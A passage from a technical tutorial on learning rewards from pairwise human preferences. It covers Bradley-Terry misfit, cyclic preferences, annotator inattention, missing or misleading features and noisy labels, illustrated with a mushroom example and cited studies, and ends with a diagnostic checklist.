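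The 3-point gain in accuracy from adding length is particularly surprising because preferred responses in this dataset are on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones (956 against 940). Length may matter more in combination with the text, for example if people like long explanations but short refusals. Oprea and Bâra find that the individual features have weak effects and attribute their influence to interactions.

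This experiment doesn't show that feature information reduces the number of comparisons needed. Both versions of each model learned from the same large dataset, and no annotator answered a question about a feature. Training both versions on, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons would show whether the measured features are most useful when comparisons are scarce.

Crome also treats answer length differently from Oprea and Bâra's models. Srivastava and colleagues give length as an example of a misleading cue and train their reward model to ignore it, while Oprea and Bâra include it as an input because it helps predict the annotators' choices. Testing on more pairs from HH-RLHF can't show which approach is better, because a habit the annotators share, such as favouring longer answers, helps predict the test labels as well as the training labels.

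## Checking what the estimate has converged to

More comparisons reduce the random error in an estimate, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about how people answer or make up for a missing feature. Suppose the two mushrooms in every pair differ by one step in smell and one step in height, and the better-smelling one is also taller 90% of the time. If the learner has no record of smell, then after 10,000 comparisons its estimate of the height weight is about 0.68, with a standard error of 0.02, even though the true weight is −1.

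### When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a Bradley-Terry fit approaches the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compared them. If some reward reproduces every probability exactly, these proportions don't affect the predictions for the pairs asked about. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs were compared and how often.

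*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are one step apart, like mushrooms A, B and C from the basket. The table uses log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2 for the three pairs, on the assumption that people compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | True gap | How often people pick the better one | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
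| A and C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

Most people choose correctly in every pair, yet the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the learner picks B. When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total share of wins. B's total is higher than A's because B beats C so often. If more than about 42% of the questions compared A with B and the rest were split equally between the other two pairs, the fit would rank A first, even with the same preferences.

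The problem is visible in the log odds. A is ahead of B by 0.4 and B is ahead of C by 2, so A should be ahead of C by 2.4, but it is ahead by only 0.4. Xing proves that scores matching all the probabilities exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. With real answers, the sums also contain sampling noise, so an analyst has to compare them with sums from answers simulated from the model.

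Xing ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations (p = 0.008). The misfit is therefore probably real but small, at roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after a correction for noise. Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence for a misfit (p = 0.06).

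A stable estimate is little evidence that the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues simulated 131,072 comparisons with and without a violation of the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted reward came about equally close to its limit in both cases, but its average error in choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points without the violation and 6.6 with it.

They also suggest checking whether the winning and losing responses are statistically independent given the prompt, since independence guarantees that some Bradley-Terry reward fits. But failing this check is weak evidence against the model. If a learner draws two options at random and a perfect Bradley-Terry chooser picks one, the winner and loser are still dependent, because when the loser is very good, the winner is usually even better.

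### Cyclic preferences

In a cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference holds 70% of the time and all pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three options equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

A bilinear model can represent the cycle by replacing the weight vector with a matrix. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use

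$$P(x\text{ preferred to }x')=\mu\big(\phi(x)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x')\big),\qquad \Theta^\top=-\Theta,$$

where $\mu$ is a curve such as $\sigma$. The condition on $\Theta$, called skew-symmetry, ensures that exchanging the two options reverses the sign of the score. With two features, take

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and place three options at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The score of each against the next is $\sin 120^\circ=0.87$, so each beats the next 70% of the time. The linear reward is a special case. If every option also has a constant feature equal to 1, putting $\theta$ in the last column of $\Theta$, $-\theta^\top$ in the last row and zeros elsewhere gives the usual gap $\theta^\top\Delta$.

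A cycle has no best option, so the learner searches for a Nash equilibrium, here a random policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three options on the circle, the equilibrium is to pick each with probability 1/3.

This flexibility takes more data. With 100 features, a linear reward has 100 weights, while a skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950 free entries, or 197 if its rank is limited to 2. The regret bound for the greedy algorithm that Lee and colleagues study contains $d^2\sqrt{T/C}$, where $C$ measures how well the available options cover the feature space. The bounds for the best linear algorithms from the earlier section contain $d\sqrt T$, though for a different kind of regret. When the penalty for leaving a reference policy is strong enough, a bound of order $\eta d^4(\log T)^2/C$ applies to the greedy algorithm instead. A second algorithm explores first and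 then commits to a policy. Its bound is $\sqrt{\eta rT}/C^2$ for a matrix of rank $2r$, with no explicit $d$.

Before fitting the larger model, an analyst should check whether individual annotators have cyclic preferences or the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. Suppose a third of the annotators rank the mushrooms A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. An ordinary reward function fits each person's ranking, but in the pooled votes two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A bilinear model would describe these votes well and recommend a random mushroom, while a model with separate weights for each person would recommend each person's favourite. The Chatbot Arena votes also pool many people and prompts, so the misfit there could have the same cause.

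### When people overlook the difference

A pair that splits people almost evenly may contain two equally good options, or one much better option whose advantage is hard to notice. Xing models both cases by writing the log odds of an answer as

$$\eta+\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much attention the true difference gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the first option or the one that sounds more confident. In the three-mushroom example, $\beta$ is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

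Suppose one of two mushrooms is better by 2, $\eta$ is 0, and the learner knows the size of the gap but not which mushroom is better. With $\beta=1$, people pick the better mushroom 88% of the time, and one answer gives 0.47 bits about which it is. With $\beta=0.1$, they pick it 55% of the time. The answers are then almost as unpredictable as coin flips, but each gives only 0.007 bits.

Xing derives a lower bound on the number of answers that any method needs to identify the better option. If the gap is $\delta$ in one direction or the other and the error probability must be at most $\alpha$, then

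$$n\ge\frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta\tanh(\beta\delta/2)}.$$

For $\delta=2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is 2 answers with $\beta=1$ and 82 with $\beta=0.1$. A majority vote would need 3 and about 270, respectively. When $\beta\delta$ is small, the bound grows in proportion to $1/(\beta\delta)^2$, so halving the attention $\beta$ quadruples the number of answers.

A second bound covers the choice among many candidate rewards and holds no matter how the learner selects its questions. Active selection can avoid low-attention pairs, but it can't make people notice what they overlook. The rules for choosing pairs may even make things worse, because they treat a predicted 50–50 split as a sign that a question is informative.

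Consistent inattention is harder to detect than uneven inattention. Suppose people judge mushrooms from photographs with a small caption about the smell, so smell has only a tenth of its proper influence. The estimate then approaches (0.2, −1, 0), and the learner picks (0, 0, 0) over (2, 1, 0), losing 3 in reward. Yet the log odds around every loop still sum to zero, and the predictions for new answers are perfectly calibrated. Xing proves that, in general, comparisons alone can't separate reward from attention and defaults.

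Xing recommends recording response times as well. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time gave 0.035. But the differences in that task were all visible. Under the drift-diffusion model from the section on choosing pairs, a large gap people barely notice and a small gap they see clearly produce the same choices and response times. Response times alone would therefore not reveal the problem with the photographs.

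A more direct remedy is to have people judge some of the same pairs again under better conditions, here with the mushrooms in hand, and fit separate weights to those judgments. If the smell weight rises from 0.2 to 2 while the height weight stays the same, the low smell weight came from using photographs. For long answers from a language model, better conditions might mean more time and access to sources, which makes each judgment expensive, and even a careful reader may miss some flaws.

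### When a relevant feature is missing

In the opening example, the two mushrooms in every pair differ by one step in smell and one step in height. If the better-smelling mushroom is the taller one, the person picks the taller with probability $\sigma(2-1)=0.73$. If it is the shorter one, they pick the taller with probability $\sigma(-2-1)=0.05$. The person therefore picks the taller mushroom in $0.9\times0.73+0.1\times0.05=66\%$ of comparisons, and a learner given only height needs a height weight of 0.68 to match that rate.

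New pairs from the same wood won't expose the mistake, because the taller mushroom also wins 66% of those. In a wood where smell and height are unrelated, the taller mushroom wins only 39% of pairs. A learner trained there would get a height weight of −0.45. This has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, since differences in smell that the learner can't see act as extra noise.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. When the reward model had information about the food, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food,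 so the fault lay in the learned reward. The learned reward gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some to joint angles that don't matter.

Recording every available feature has its own risk. In a second experiment, the reward models had all the relevant information, many irrelevant features and 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
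|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, arm speed happened to be slightly correlated with reward in the data, so the policy made the arm spin. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the result. This supports asking people which features matter, but the feeding example shows the harm in leaving out a feature that does matter. These reward models were neural networks, which can fail in more ways than a linear reward. For linear predictors, *CARMO* (2024) notes that features independent of the reward get a weight of zero in principle, but that small correlations in the training data can look useful and then reverse when the queries change.

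In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried to learn a missing feature from the comparisons. They started with four hand-written driving features, including keeping to a lane and avoiding collisions, and added a fifth computed by a small neural network. For each of 15 people, they trained the network and the feature weights on 70 comparisons, used 30 more to select the best networks, and tested on another 75.

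The extra feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. With 75 test pairs per person, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain 14 improvements out of 15. The best drives under the hand-written features were almost identical for nearly everyone, but adding the extra feature made them visibly different from person to person.

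A learned feature can only use information that the network receives. Katz and colleagues gave their network the distance between two cars but not which car was in front, so the feature couldn't express a preference for being ahead. When they added an input about the cars' relative motion, the feature learned for one person showed that preference. Similarly, in the feeding task, training would not recover information about the food from inputs that omit it. The method also needs pairs that differ on the missing feature, but the learner chose its questions using only the four features it already had.

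*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses differences between annotators to decide which learned features should count. Their comparisons will identify these features if every annotator's reward depends on all of them and no misleading feature influences every annotator. The first condition fails for matters of taste, since a feature that only some people care about would look misleading. The second fails if length is a misleading feature and everyone favours long answers.

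### When feature answers mislead

Pragmatic augmentation treats a feature that a person doesn't mention as irrelevant, so forgetting to mention features biases the weights. Suppose again that every pair differs by one step in smell and one in height, but now the two differences are unrelated. The person always mentions smell but mentions height only some of the time, regardless of the pair. The table shows the estimate with unlimited data if every answer counts equally, however many copies it generates.

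| Answers that mention height | Smell weight | Height weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | −1 |
| 90% | 1.92 | −0.86 |
| 50% | 1.74 | −0.43 |
| 0% | 1.67 | 0 |

If the person instead always mentions height and never smell, swapping sets the smell weight to zero, as if the learner had never recorded smell. With the correlated pairs from the opening example, the height weight again approaches 0.68. A person who dislikes tall mushrooms and says that height matters would teach the learner to pick tall ones. The cautious form of swapping that Peng and colleagues use doesn't prevent this.

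People may also mention only the points in favour of their choice. Someone who picks a fragrant mushroom despite its height might explain the choice by smell alone. With the unrelated pairs, and no copies when the chosen mushroom is worse on both features, the estimate approaches (2.21, −1.21), so both weights are too large. Asking "did anything count against it?" would supply the omitted feature, but people would have to answer another question.

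Mistakes in the comparisons can also depend on features. If people give the wrong answer to 20% of questions at random, on top of the usual Bradley-Terry noise, the estimate from the unrelated pairs approaches (0.89, −0.32), which is too small but has the right signs. If the same number of mistakes all occur in pairs where the better-smelling mushroom is also the shorter one, perhaps because small mushrooms are hard to examine, the estimate approaches (0.68, +0.32), which wrongly implies that people like tall mushrooms.

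*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies such mistakes in simulated walking and running tasks. It defines feature-dependent noise as noise in which the probability of reversing an answer depends on the features of the two options. Some versions reverse answers about similar movements, some about pairs with very different joint forces, and some about pairs for which the current reward model's prediction is uncertain. Most experiments use RIME, a method that removes or reverses answers that strongly disagree with the reward model's predictions.

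This strategy works poorly when the reward model has already learned the mistakes, because those mistakes are no longer surprising. With 10% of answers reversed, feature-dependent noise gave a lower final score than random noise in 83% of cases, although many gaps were smaller than the variation between the five runs. The largest effects came at higher error rates. In one running task with 40% of answers reversed, the score was 309 with random noise and 2 when the mistakes fell on the pairs where the model's predictions were least certain.

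The overall error rate is a poor predictor of how much wrong answers lower the score, because mistakes about nearly equal options can be much less harmful than random ones. In a walking task at the same error rate, the score was 360 when the mistakes were about similar movements and 120 when they were random. A small vision-language model that judged images of a pole balanced on a cart gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly about similar images. Training on its answers gave a score of −201, compared with −2,237 for random mistakes at the same rate.

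Li and colleagues also report that, on three tasks, RIME was not the best of four methods in 94%, 63% and 56% of cases. If all four were equally good, each would fail to be best in 75% of cases, so only the 94% figure is evidence against RIME.

### A short checklist

1. Compute the eigenvalues of Σ, after putting the features on comparable scales. With weak preferences, the standard error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is about $2/\sqrt{n\lambda}$, so 400 answers and an eigenvalue of 0.01 give a standard error of 1. Comparisons among A, B and C alone give an eigenvalue of zero, because the features of each add up to 3. Good eigenvalues say nothing about features that are not on the list.

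2. Measure the likelihood and calibration on held-out answers. The average loss should be well below 0.693, the value for coin flips, and close to that of a more flexible model. Calibration needs checking separately for different kinds of pair. In the three-mushroom example, the predictions for A–C and B–C are each wrong by 13 percentage points, but in opposite directions, so a plot that groups predictions between 70% and 80% would show no error.

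3. Refit the weights on resampled data, drawing whole annotators and whole contexts instead of single answers. Then fit each source of data separately. In the opening example, resampling single answers would only confirm the estimate of 0.68, while a separate fit for a wood without the correlation would give −0.45.

4. Compare the fitted signs with direct answers about features, such as whether the person prefers tall or short mushrooms. Some of these answers must stay out of the fit, because the joint loss pulls the weights towards agreement with them. This check would catch the wrong sign on height, but not a smell weight of 0.2 that should be 2.

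5. Test the estimate on pairs unlike those asked about, including pairs that contain the options the learner would now choose. In the opening example, 50 comparisons from a wood without the correlation would be enough. The learner would expect the taller mushroom to win 66% of them, and it would win about 39%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Some of these pairs should go to people who have more time and better information than the original annotators, who might overlook the same things again.
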